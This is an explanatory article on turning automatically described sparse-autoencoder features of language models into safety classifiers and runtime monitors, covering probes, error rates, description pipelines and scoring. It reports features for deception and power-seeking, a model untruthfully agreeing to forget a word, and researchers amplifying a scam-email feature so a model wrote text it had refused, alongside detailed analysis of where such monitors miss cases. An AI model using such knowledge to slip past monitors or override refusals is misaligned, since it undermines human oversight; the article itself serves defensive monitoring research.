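# Building safety classifiers from automatically labelled interpretability features

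## Features, descriptions, probes and monitors

A safety classifier sorts the text that a language model reads or writes into classes such as "harmful" and "harmless". It can work from the text itself or from the numbers the model computes while processing it. One way to build a classifier from those numbers comes from interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. Researchers break the numbers down into many thousands of components, and another language model writes a short description of each. A safety team then searches the descriptions for the harm it wants to detect and builds the classifier from the matching components.

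### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. The activations that matter here mostly come from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

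Many of a model's neurons, the single units inside a layer, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Interpreting a model one neuron at a time therefore often fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so a monitor that used this neuron to detect one of them would also flag the other three.

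The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles, and a network can use these to represent the concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 study of very small networks, showed that superposition can arise in training when each concept is rare in the data. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that if a layer's neurons respond to far more concepts than there are neurons, the average neuron must respond to more than one.

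Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several unrelated inputs. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy case with one neuron and four equally common inputs, each of which calls for a different next token. The model's average prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) is about 0.8 if the neuron fires on only one input and about 0.7 if it fires on two. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires on two inputs, even though nothing is in superposition. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has yet measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

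### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of an existing model, which they leave unchanged. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes how active each feature is:

$$z_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

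Here $x$ is the activation, and $e_i$ and $b_i$ are a vector and a number that the SAE learns for feature $i$. If the sum in the brackets is negative, the feature is off. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from whatever is on:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length one, and $c$ is a constant vector. Training lowers the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

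over a great many activations. The first term is the error of the reconstruction. The second is a charge for every bit of feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the price. Without that charge, a dictionary with more features than dimensions could rebuild activations well by switching on hundreds or thousands of features at once, and no single one would need to mean anything.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with this kind of loss on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model from Anthropic. Their dictionaries had roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features missed up to 35% of it. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

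Some newer SAEs replace the penalty on active features with a fixed limit on their number. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs that Alibaba's Qwen team released for its own models, the encoder keeps only the 50 or 100 most active features on each token and sets the rest to zero. For Qwen3-8B, the dictionary has about 65,000 features, sixteen times the length of the activation vector. Because of the limit, a feature used as an alarm may fail to register on a token if enough other features are more active.

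After this training, a feature is a numbered entry with a direction and a record of where it fires, but no description. The description is added later, typically by a language model (the explainer) that reads passages on which the feature is strongly active and writes down what they have in common.

Suppose that feature 20,417 of an SAE has the description "threats of violence". On the message "I'm coming to your house tonight and I'm bringing a knife", the feature is off for the first few tokens, rises to 2.0 at "tonight" and reaches 6.2 at "knife". The feature and its numbers are invented, but descriptions of this type are common. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists real ones for an SAE on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, including "references to threats and safety concerns related to individuals or animals" and "terms related to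 mass destruction and weapons".

### Probes and monitors

A raw-activation probe makes no use of the dictionary. It is a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, that takes the activation directly and returns a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

To train it, a team collects examples with class labels, which mark whether each example is, for instance, a threat. Training then sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $p$ is high for threats and low for everything else. For Qwen3-8B that means 4,096 weights, none of which a person could interpret.

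An SAE probe uses the same formula, with feature activations in place of $x$. It may use thousands of features or very few, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) includes probes that use just one. The probe's weights are learned from class labels, which many studies also use to select the features.

A message has many tokens but a classifier must give one answer, so both sorts of probe need a rule for pooling values across tokens. Two common choices are to use only the last token or to take the maximum of each value over the whole message. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, found that this choice significantly affects performance. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) also tries a cruder input that records only whether each feature was on or off.

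Any of these classifiers becomes a monitor when it runs while the model is in use and flags or stops what it detects. Running one adds little computation, because the model computes its activations anyway. A raw-activation probe on Qwen3-8B adds 4,096 multiplications per token. The encoder of a 65,000-feature SAE adds about 270 million, or roughly 3% of what an eight-billion-parameter model needs to process the token.

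### Measuring errors

Suppose a team tests the invented feature on 1,000 messages, 100 of which contain a real threat, and flags a message if the feature fires anywhere in it.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No threat | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 80 of 125, or 64%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%.

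Precision depends on how common threats are, and threats usually make up a far larger share of test sets than of real traffic. If one message in a thousand is a threat, 100,000 messages contain 100 threats and 99,900 harmless messages. With the same recall and false positive rate, the detector catches 80 threats and raises 4,995 false alarms, so precision falls from 64% to under 2%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks examples before anyone chooses a threshold. It equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.0. If the score is just whether the feature fired, a random threat outscores a random harmless message when the feature fires on the threat and not on the harmless message, which happens with probability 0.80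 × 0.95 = 0.76. The two tie 23% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.76 + 0.115 = 0.875 in both the test set and the live traffic. A monitor with a respectable AUROC can therefore still produce more false alarms than its reviewers can handle.

### The proposal

The proposal is to build a detector directly from feature descriptions. A team searches a catalogue of described features for "threats" or "violence", reads the results, keeps the features that seem to fit and flags any text on which one of them fires. Neuronpedia, an open platform that covers models from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 4 31B, already lets users search 50 million features and other directions by the similarity of a query to their descriptions. *Qwen-Scope* already uses the same flagging rule in a detector for toxic text, which flags an example if any selected feature fires on any token and has no weights to train. However, the Qwen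 team used class labels to select the features, while the proposal would have people select them by reading the descriptions.

The main attraction of using feature descriptions is that building a detector takes fewer labelled examples. Templeton and colleagues argue that an SAE needs to be trained only once to yield millions of features, whereas a probe may need a purpose-built dataset for every concept. The benefit would be largest for rare harms, of which a company may have few genuine examples. Testing the detector still requires class labels, which are needed to fill in a table like the one above. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) does without harmful examples in a different way. It selects features by how often they fire on safe text and treats unsafe text as an anomaly.

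The other advantage of a feature-based classifier is that a reviewer can see why it raised an alarm. The reviewer might see that feature 20,417, labelled "threats of violence", fired at "knife", and disagree. A raw-activation probe gives only a probability, so the reviewer has to guess the reason. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues also hope that classifiers on a model's internals, which include both kinds of probe, may fail on different inputs from safeguards such as fine-tuning, so that a developer can use them together.

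In 2023 *Towards Monosemanticity*, one of the first large SAE studies, listed monitoring a network for a specific feature as one use of a good dictionary. The following year Templeton and colleagues reported features in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, power-seeking, secrecy, scam emails and the development of biological weapons. They found most of the features they were looking for by running chosen prompts and inspecting which features fired, with help from automatic descriptions. Adjusting some of the features also changed the model's behaviour. When the researchers held the scam-email feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote a scam email that it otherwise refused to write.

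"Scaling Monosemanticity" warned against reading much into the mere existence of safety-relevant features, because there is a difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying". A model that has processed many stories of betrayal will have features for betrayal. The paper treated when these features activate as the open question, and said it had not shown any feature to be useful for safety. In one of its examples, the model was asked to forget a word and untruthfully agreed. The feature that the researchers noticed just before its answer was one for internal conflicts and dilemmas, which a search of the catalogue for "deception" could easily have missed.

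### What has to hold

The proposal works only if the concept has a feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it occurred in the training data. By their estimate, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features, so rare, dangerous topics may not have features of their own. Information about such a topic may still be in the activation, spread over several broader features. A concept can also be split among narrower features. One "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became eleven in the largest, and a team that picked only one of the eleven would miss most references to the city.

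The description must also fit the feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat a description as a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour, to be tested on examples that the explainer did not see. Li and colleagues ranked features by how much more often they fire on harmful prompts than on ordinary instructions. A feature described as "words related to pedicure and related beauty treatments" ranked slightly above one for self-harm and suicide. The pedicure feature may respond to the letters "ped", which also begin "pedophilia", but nobody searching the descriptions for child abuse would have picked it.

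Finally, the feature must fire on the cases that matter, and an accurate description does not guarantee this. Templeton and colleagues used a language model to rate how well the text that activates a feature matches its description. They found it harder to measure how reliably the feature fires on text that matches the description, which determines recall. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a feature can also stay off when the information is present, because a more specialised feature fires in its place on some inputs. For example, a feature described as "threats of violence" might fire on "The jury heard that he had threatened to stab his neighbour", which fits the description but only reports a threat. The same feature might miss "Lovely kids you have, and they walk home alone", which is a threat but contains no violent words.

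## How descriptions of features are generated

Most feature descriptions come from an automated pipeline. A program runs a large body of text, the corpus, through the model and records where each feature fires. It then picks excerpts, marks the active tokens in them and sends them to the explainer for a description. In the standard version the explainer gets no other information about the feature, so anything missing from the excerpts will be missing from the description.

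### From neurons to a public catalogue

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the method at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) recount in *Automated Interpretability*, Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated each neuron most. They scored each description by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activity, then comparing the prediction with the real activity. Just over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI reported that the vast majority scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the method's highest-confidence descriptions.

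SAE features are easier to describe in a phrase than polysemantic neurons. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source pipeline that used Llama 3.1 70B to write descriptions of SAE features, and estimated that describing a million features would cost $200. On one of their tests, where guessing scores 0.5, the median description scored 0.76 for features of a large SAE on Google's Gemma 2 9B and at most 0.62 for the same model's neurons.

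Neuronpedia is the main public catalogue of such descriptions. It began as a site where volunteers explained neurons, and *Announcing Neuronpedia* described its shift to hosting SAE features. Each entry lists the method and explainer used to produce a description, which matters because the methods differ at nearly every step.

### The corpus

Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens from RedPajama-v2, an open collection of training text, split into 256-token passages. They tested an SAE with about 131,000 features per layer on Gemma 2 9B. On average, 15% of a layer's features never fired on this corpus, and 30% fired at most 200 times. With 1,024-token passages, the length used to train the SAE, only 5% never fired. With short passages from the Pile, a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, 1% never fired. A feature may therefore lack a description only because the corpus contained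 nothing that activates it.

The corpus also affects the descriptions of features that do fire. If the invented feature 20,417, "threats of violence", fires on one token in 50,000, ten million tokens will yield 200 active tokens, in perhaps 100 passages. If the corpus consists mainly of web pages, most of those passages will be crime reports and scenes from thrillers, and few will be private messages, which a monitor might have to read. The explainer could therefore write "threats of violence" without having seen any threat that one real person sent to another.

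### The choice of excerpts

The program next has to choose among those 100 passages. Suppose they include these five, which are as invented as the feature:

| Excerpt | Peak activation |
|---|---|
| "Open this door or I'll cut your throat," he hissed. | 9.1 |
| I'm coming to your house tonight and I'm bringing a knife | 6.2 |
| The jury heard that he had threatened to stab his neighbour | 3.4 |
| My sister will murder me if I'm late again | 1.8 |
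| City threatened to tear the home defence apart | 0.7 |

Bills and colleagues used only the strongest activations. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods common on Neuronpedia that do the same. One shows the explainer a feature's top five examples, and the other shows its top 20. An explainer shown excerpts like the first two would reasonably write "threats of violence", but a detector that flags any activation above zero would flag all five excerpts.

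Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions generated from a feature's top examples with descriptions generated from examples spread evenly over ten levels of activation. The spread sample raised the median score from 0.73 to 0.77 on the same test. Descriptions from top examples were better at ruling out text on which the feature does not fire, but worse at recognising text on which it fires weakly. For one feature, the top examples produced a description about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. The spread sample showed that the feature also fires on "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and the score rose from 0.80 to 0.95.

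A wider sample can also hide the pattern. Another feature's top examples were about food and leftovers, and the description based on them scored 0.89. When the explainer was given a sample from the whole range instead, it described tokens near prepositions and articles, and that description scored 0.57, little better than guessing. The equivalent for feature 20,417 would be a description such as "aggressive language", which covers all five excerpts but also much text on which the feature never fires.

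### Short excerpts and marked tokens

Each excerpt in Paulo and colleagues' pipeline is 32 tokens long (roughly two dozen words). One of Neuronpedia's methods, *np_max-act-logits*, uses 24 tokens around the strongest activation. Longer excerpts would mean fewer examples or an explainer that costs more to run, and Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on longer passages. Many threats depend on such context. For example, "Lovely kids you have" is menacing if it follows a demand for money. An excerpt containing "I'll kill you" may come from a novel, a quarrel or a chat between two people playing a game, and 32 tokens are often too few to tell which, so the explainer is unlikely to detect that a feature fires only in fiction.

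The program also marks where the feature fires. Bills and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of tokens with a number beside each. Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, from the research group EleutherAI, instead puts double angle brackets around the active tokens, which keeps the text readable. The published pipeline lists the activation strengths after each example.

Both formats show where a feature fired, but not which earlier words made it fire. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Circuit Insights* that this often leads to empty descriptions such as "variety of words on variety of topics". In the second excerpt, the feature fires most strongly on "knife", although the model has by then also processed "your house" and "tonight". An explainer that focuses on the marked token might write "knives and other weapons", and a search for "threats" could then miss the feature.

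Golimblevskaia and colleagues' method, CircuitLens, traces which earlier tokens contributed to a feature's activation through the model's attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. It hides the other words in the excerpt before the explainer reads it. They built it for transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate the computation inside a layer instead of reconstructing an activation.

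### The wording

Paulo and colleagues instruct the explainer to summarise briefly what the examples share, to ignore uninformative examples and not to list alternative interpretations. These instructions make descriptions easier to read, but they also make the explainer more likely to describe a feature with two unrelated triggers in one phrase broad enough to cover both. Paulo and colleagues printed a sample of descriptions without picking the best, and one of them is "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which covers nearly every noun in English.

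A stronger explainer helps only up to a point. In the same tests, the median score was 0.70 with Llama 3.1 8B, 0.76 with the 70B version and 0.75 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human-written descriptions of 100 features also had a median of 0.75. Asking the 70B model to reason step by step before answering made almost no difference. This suggests that the excerpts now limit scores more than the explainer's skill does, at least on these tests.

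Two explainer models can produce very different descriptions of the same neuron. Neuronpedia lists two descriptions of one neuron in GPT-2 Small, both made with the same method. GPT-4 Turbo wrote "words that indicate personal names or locations", while GPT-5 wrote about a specific NBA player and sequences of repeated numerals. Neither description has a score. A search for "basketball" would find the neuron only through GPT-5's description.

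### Descriptions from a feature's effect on output

A different source of evidence is what the feature makes the model write. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways of obtaining it. The cheaper one, VocabProj, needs no corpus. It takes the feature's direction $d$ and computes

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d)$$

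where LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns its last activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The largest entries of $w$ belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most, and the smallest to those it suppresses. The explainer gets 50 of each. The other method, TokenChange, holds the feature at a high value while the model processes 32 short random prompts, and records which tokens' scores change most.

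They compared these methods with descriptions from top examples in two tests. In the input test, another model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first group activated it more on average. In the output test, a judge model saw three sets of text and had to pick the one that the model had written with the feature turned up. Descriptions from top examples did better on the input test, and output-based descriptions did better on the output test. The largest gaps were 15 to 30 percentage points, but some were much smaller. For Gemma 2, combining both kinds of evidence improved on the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests.

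A detector depends on what makes a feature fire, so the gain on the input test is the one that matters. Output evidence alone can mislead. For example, one feature studied by Gur-Arieh and colleagues fires mainly on sentences about business competition but promotes words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". A team looking for violent content might choose it from an output-based description and end up flagging financial news. When the researchers compared VocabProj descriptions with top-example descriptions for 100 features, they judged 41% of the pairs similar and 13% unrelated. In 23%, the two descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, and in the other 23%, the output-based description was more general.

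Some features are understood mainly by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation but can't be described simply by the inputs that activate it. In 2025 Neuronpedia added a method that shows the explainer the tokens a feature promotes as well as the excerpts. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, reports that this method is better at identifying features whose function is to produce a particular next token.

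Output evidence can also help activate features that never fired on the corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as dead and built prompts from the tokens each one promotes or suppresses. They activated 62% of the features from the residual stream, but only 9% of those from the MLP. In 73% of the successes, the prompt was just a start-of-text marker and one token. Such a prompt shows that the feature can fire, but it is weak evidence about which ordinary sentences would activate it.

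### Structured descriptions

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* questioned whether ordinary English is a good medium for descriptions. Boggust and colleagues replace it with a small formal language. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches all forms of a word, and a "field" matches anything in a category of meaning. A description can join these in sequence, offer alternatives, make a part optional or restrict a pattern to a context.

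The English phrase "threats of violence" could stand for several of these patterns. Here are three, with the sentences each would match:

| Structured description | "The storm threatens the coast" | "Bring a knife for the bread" | "I'm coming to your house with a knife" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[:lexeme threaten:]` | yes | no | no |
| `[:field weapon:]` | no | yes | yes |
| `@{:context threat:}([:field weapon:])` | no | no | yes |

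Only the last would be much use in a threat detector, and a reader can quickly tell them apart. Boggust and colleagues tested the language on 100 features per layer from three sets of SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. The structured descriptions were about as accurate as English ones and shorter, with a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for the two English methods. For a feature that fires on the number 54, one English method produced a sentence about years, times and numeric references associated with events, while the structured description was `[:symbol 54:]`.

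Precise patterns are clearer and more consistent than English phrases. The explainer still writes them from a feature's top ten examples, though, so a pattern can leave out the weak activations just as an English phrase does.

### Explainers that read the direction

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, do away with excerpts when describing a new feature. They take a language model and add the feature's direction to its activations at one layer, over a stretch of a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation:

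$$h' = h + \alpha\, \bar{n}\, \hat{d}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation at a token, $\hat{d}$ is the direction scaled to length one, $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activations in that stretch and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They then train the later layers of the model to write the feature's description. The trained model can describe a feature that was not in its training data from the direction alone. This avoids running a corpus through the model for each new SAE and could in principle cover features too rare to fire in such a corpus.

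The training examples are Neuronpedia descriptions that a language model had filtered for quality. The test measures how often a new description agrees with Neuronpedia's. The best version, with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, reached 52% agreement on features that met the standard used for training and 56% on features that met a stricter one. It reached 80.5% on low-numbered features, which the SAE's training favours. Agreement was lower in later layers and smaller models, and did not exceed 11% in any test with a one-billion-parameter model at a late layer.

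Agreement with the Neuronpedia descriptions is a limited measure, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge, because those descriptions may be wrong. The model learned from descriptions of top-activating examples and may have learned their biases. The test features all had good descriptions already, so the results do not show how well the method works on features that the standard pipeline cannot describe, where it would be most useful.

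### Comparing a feature with its neighbours

In the standard pipeline, the explainer receives only text on which the feature fires. Without similar text on which the feature stayed off, it may describe a feature as "threats of violence" when the feature fires only on threats in crime fiction. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant share of descriptions could not distinguish a feature from others with similar directions.

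Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, address this with a contrastive prompt. They selected 75 features of an SAE on Llama 3.2 3B whose average activity differed between harmful and harmless prompts. For each feature, the explainer receives six prompts that activate that feature strongly but activate the other selected features of the same class much less. It also receives the eight prompts with the highest activation and the eight with the lowest. The explainer must give the feature a name of three to six words and state what it fires on, what it does not fire on, what sets it apart and which cases do not fit.

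One result, feature 3915, is close to the invented example. It is named "Abuse/harassment and humiliating-harm requests", and its entry lists threats, bullying, mockery and hate-targeted insults among its triggers, and coding tasks and small talk about the weather among its non-triggers. Someone choosing features for a threat detector would learn from the triggers that the feature covers much more than threats. The non-triggers are less informative, because a sparse feature is at zero on most text, so the eight lowest prompts will rarely include near misses such as a court report.

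Two researchers rated 25 of the names against each feature's top 50 prompts and gave them an average score of about 0.77 out of 1. Habibi and colleagues did not rate names written without the contrast, so it is unknown how much the contrast improves the names.

An explainer can also look for counterexamples. OpenAI found in 2023 that scores rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its description after checking them. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) use an agent that proposes competing descriptions and tests them on prompts written for the purpose, in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. They report that this produces better descriptions than a single attempt. For feature 20,417, such an agent could write a threat, a news report of the same threat and a joke in the same words, and see which activate the feature.

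Descriptions can be accurate for each feature separately and still miss how two features relate. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool that shows people the examples for two similar features together. Three interpretability researchers used it to examine an SAE with 16,384 features on Gemma 2 9B. One of them found that feature 13143 fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while feature 13256 fires on "state". The first feature seemed to cover every such word except "state". Each description was faithful to its own feature, but the researcher noticed the exception only when reading the two sets of examples together.

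The same thing could happen with threats. Suppose one feature fires on every kind of violent threat except those containing the word "kill", and another fires on the threats that contain it. The descriptions "threats of violence" and "threats to kill" would both look right. A team that kept only the first feature, because its description sounds broader, would miss every threat containing the word "kill".

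Splits of this type were rare in the study. In their sessions, the three researchers put 57, 18 and 42 features in that category. They classed 45% to 51% of all features as well explained and 43% to 46% as noisy, meaning their examples had no coherent pattern. A better prompt cannot fix a noisy feature, because the problem is in the SAE.

These percentages are rough. Each researcher assigned final categories by hand to only about 100 features, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest. Kim and colleagues checked the results against 233 features that one of them had labelled with the help of Claude Opus 4.8. On macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights each category equally, the researchers' own judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's extensions only 0.23 to 0.29. A fully automatic rule, which relied mostly on the descriptions' scores, classed 58% of the noisy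 features in the check as "well explained".

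## How descriptions are scored and what the scores measure

Neuronpedia holds far more descriptions than people could check, so a second language model, the scorer, tests them. The scorer receives a description and some passages, but not the feature's activity, and uses the description to predict where the feature fires. The better the predictions match the real activity, the higher the score. Because of how the tests choose their passages, a high score gives a safety team some evidence of the feature's precision as a detector but almost none of its recall.

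### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In simulation, the test that Bills and colleagues used, the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations over all tokens in all passages:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Here $a_t$ is the feature's real activation on token $t$, $\hat{a}_t$ is the prediction, and the bars mark averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and 0 means they have no linear relation to them.

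The invented feature 20,417 fires only towards the end of "I'm coming to your house tonight and I'm bringing a knife". A scorer given the description "threats of violence" might also predict high values for "coming" and "house", which would lower the score even though the scorer had identified the threat.

An SAE feature is off on nearly all text, so a small random sample of passages would contain almost no activity to predict. Researchers therefore usually mix the passages that activate the feature most strongly with random ones, which is called top-and-random sampling.

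Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features by simulation, with 100 passages each, would cost about $3,600 using Llama 3.1 70B. They introduced two tests that need only yes-or-no answers and cost less than $700. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether they fit the description. The marks are on the active tokens if the feature fires in the passage, and on other tokens if it does not.

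The score for both is usually balanced accuracy:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{yes} \mid \text{feature fires}) + P(\text{no} \mid \text{feature off})\big]$$

Paulo and colleagues gave the scorer 100 activating passages per feature, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 random passages on which the feature was off. Guessing would score 0.5, and so would always answering "yes". The median description scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while random descriptions scored 0.51 on both.

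A description can do well on one test and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B whose description begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The description scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer could tell whether a marked word was such a verb. It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because such verbs occur in all sorts of passages. Detection is closer to what a monitor does, which is to classify whole messages without the relevant words marked.

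### FADE's four measures

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, argue that a single score can hide the reason a description fails, and use four.

Clarity tests whether the description is precise enough to produce text that activates the feature. A language model writes passages that match the description, and a program compares the feature's activity on them with its activity on random natural passages. The score is

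$$G = |\,2 \cdot \mathrm{AUROC} - 1\,|$$

where AUROC is the chance that the feature is more active on a matching passage than on a random one. An AUROC of 0.875 gives a clarity of 0.75, and guessing gives 0. Because of the absolute value, a neuron that becomes less active when the concept is present can also score well.

Responsiveness uses the same formula, but only on natural passages. A program samples passages from different levels of the feature's activity, and a language model rates each one 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it matches the description. The program discards the ambiguous 1s and compares the feature's activity on the 2s with its activity on the 0s.

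Purity uses the same ratings to test whether strong activity is exclusive to the described concept. The program lowers an alarm threshold step by step and computes the average precision:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

At step $j$, $p_j$ is the share of passages above the threshold that fit the description, and $r_j$ is the share of all fitting passages in the sample that are above it. Purity drops when unrelated passages activate the feature strongly.

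Faithfulness measures the feature's effect on what the model writes. The program sets the feature to several different strengths while the model continues random passages, and a language model rates whether each continuation expresses the description:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\max\big(\max_k R_k - R_0,\; 0\big)}{1 - R_0}$$

$R_k$ is the share of continuations that express the concept at strength $k$, and $R_0$ is the share with the feature switched off. If threats appear in 10% of continuations with the feature off and in 28% at the most effective strength, faithfulness is 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.2.

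Puri and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on the expression "under someone's belt" but has the description "belt". The description scores high on responsiveness and purity because the passages that activate the feature contain the word, but it scores low on clarity because a language model asked for sentences about belts writes about clothing, which doesn't activate the feature.

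Their first main finding is that many descriptions with high simulation scores had low purity. They examined published descriptions for Llama 3.1 8B from an explainer trained to do well on simulation. The top 10% by simulation score were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. A team that picked features by simulation score would therefore get some that fire strongly on text unrelated to their descriptions.

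The other main findings concern SAEs. Puri and colleagues wrote new descriptions for 1,000 neurons of Gemma 2 2B and 1,000 features from each of two SAEs on the same layer. These are the averages:

| | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE with 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| SAE with 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

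Features in the smaller SAE are purer than neurons but harder to describe precisely enough to activate them. The larger SAE scores worse than the smaller one on all four measures, probably because its features are more specific and so harder to put into words. Neuronpedia's own descriptions for the larger SAE had an average clarity of only 0.29. This is a problem when looking for a rare harm, because a larger SAE is more likely to have a feature for it, but that feature is less likely to have a good description.

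### Precision, recall and the choice of passages

Let $F$ mean that a feature fires on a passage, and $D$ that the passage fits the feature's description. If the description names exactly what a team wants to detect, the feature's precision as a detector is $P(D \mid F)$, the share of flagged passages that fit. Its recall is $P(F \mid D)$, the share of fitting passages that it flags.

Most scoring starts from passages on which the feature fires. The share of these that the scorer accepts is an estimate of $P(D \mid F)$, the precision. More such passages make the estimate more exact but give no information about recall, which depends on passages that fit the description and leave the feature off. Bayes' rule gives the missing quantity:

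$$P(F \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(D)}$$

A program can compute $P(F)$ by counting how often the feature fires. But measuring $P(D)$, how often threats occur in the corpus, requires searching the corpus for threats, including those on which the feature did not fire, and the standard pipeline does not do this.

In principle, the random non-activating passages used for detection and fuzzing could fill the gap, since some of them may contain a missed threat. In practice very few do. Suppose a corpus of ten million tokens makes 40,000 passages, and feature 20,417 fires in 100 of them:

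| | Feature fires | Feature off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 90 | 360 | 450 |
| No threat | 10 | 39,540 | 39,550 |
| Total | 100 | 39,900 | 40,000 |

The feature's precision is 90%, but it misses four threats in five, so its recall is 20%. A scorer that recognises every threat would answer "yes" to 90% of the activating passages and "no" to 99.1% of the others, giving a detection score of (0.900 + 0.991) / 2 = 0.945. If none of the 360 missed passages had contained a threat, recall would be 100% and the score would be 0.950. Raising recall from 20% to 100% therefore adds 0.005 to the score. In a test with 100 non-activating passages, a single answer changes the score by the same amount, and about 40% of such samples would contain no missed threats.

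The general form of the detection score, for a scorer that judges every passage correctly, is

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(D \mid F) + 1 - \frac{P(D)\,\big(1 - P(F \mid D)\big)}{1 - P(F)}\right]$$

Recall appears only in the fraction, where it is multiplied by $P(D)$. The rarer the harm, the less recall affects the score.

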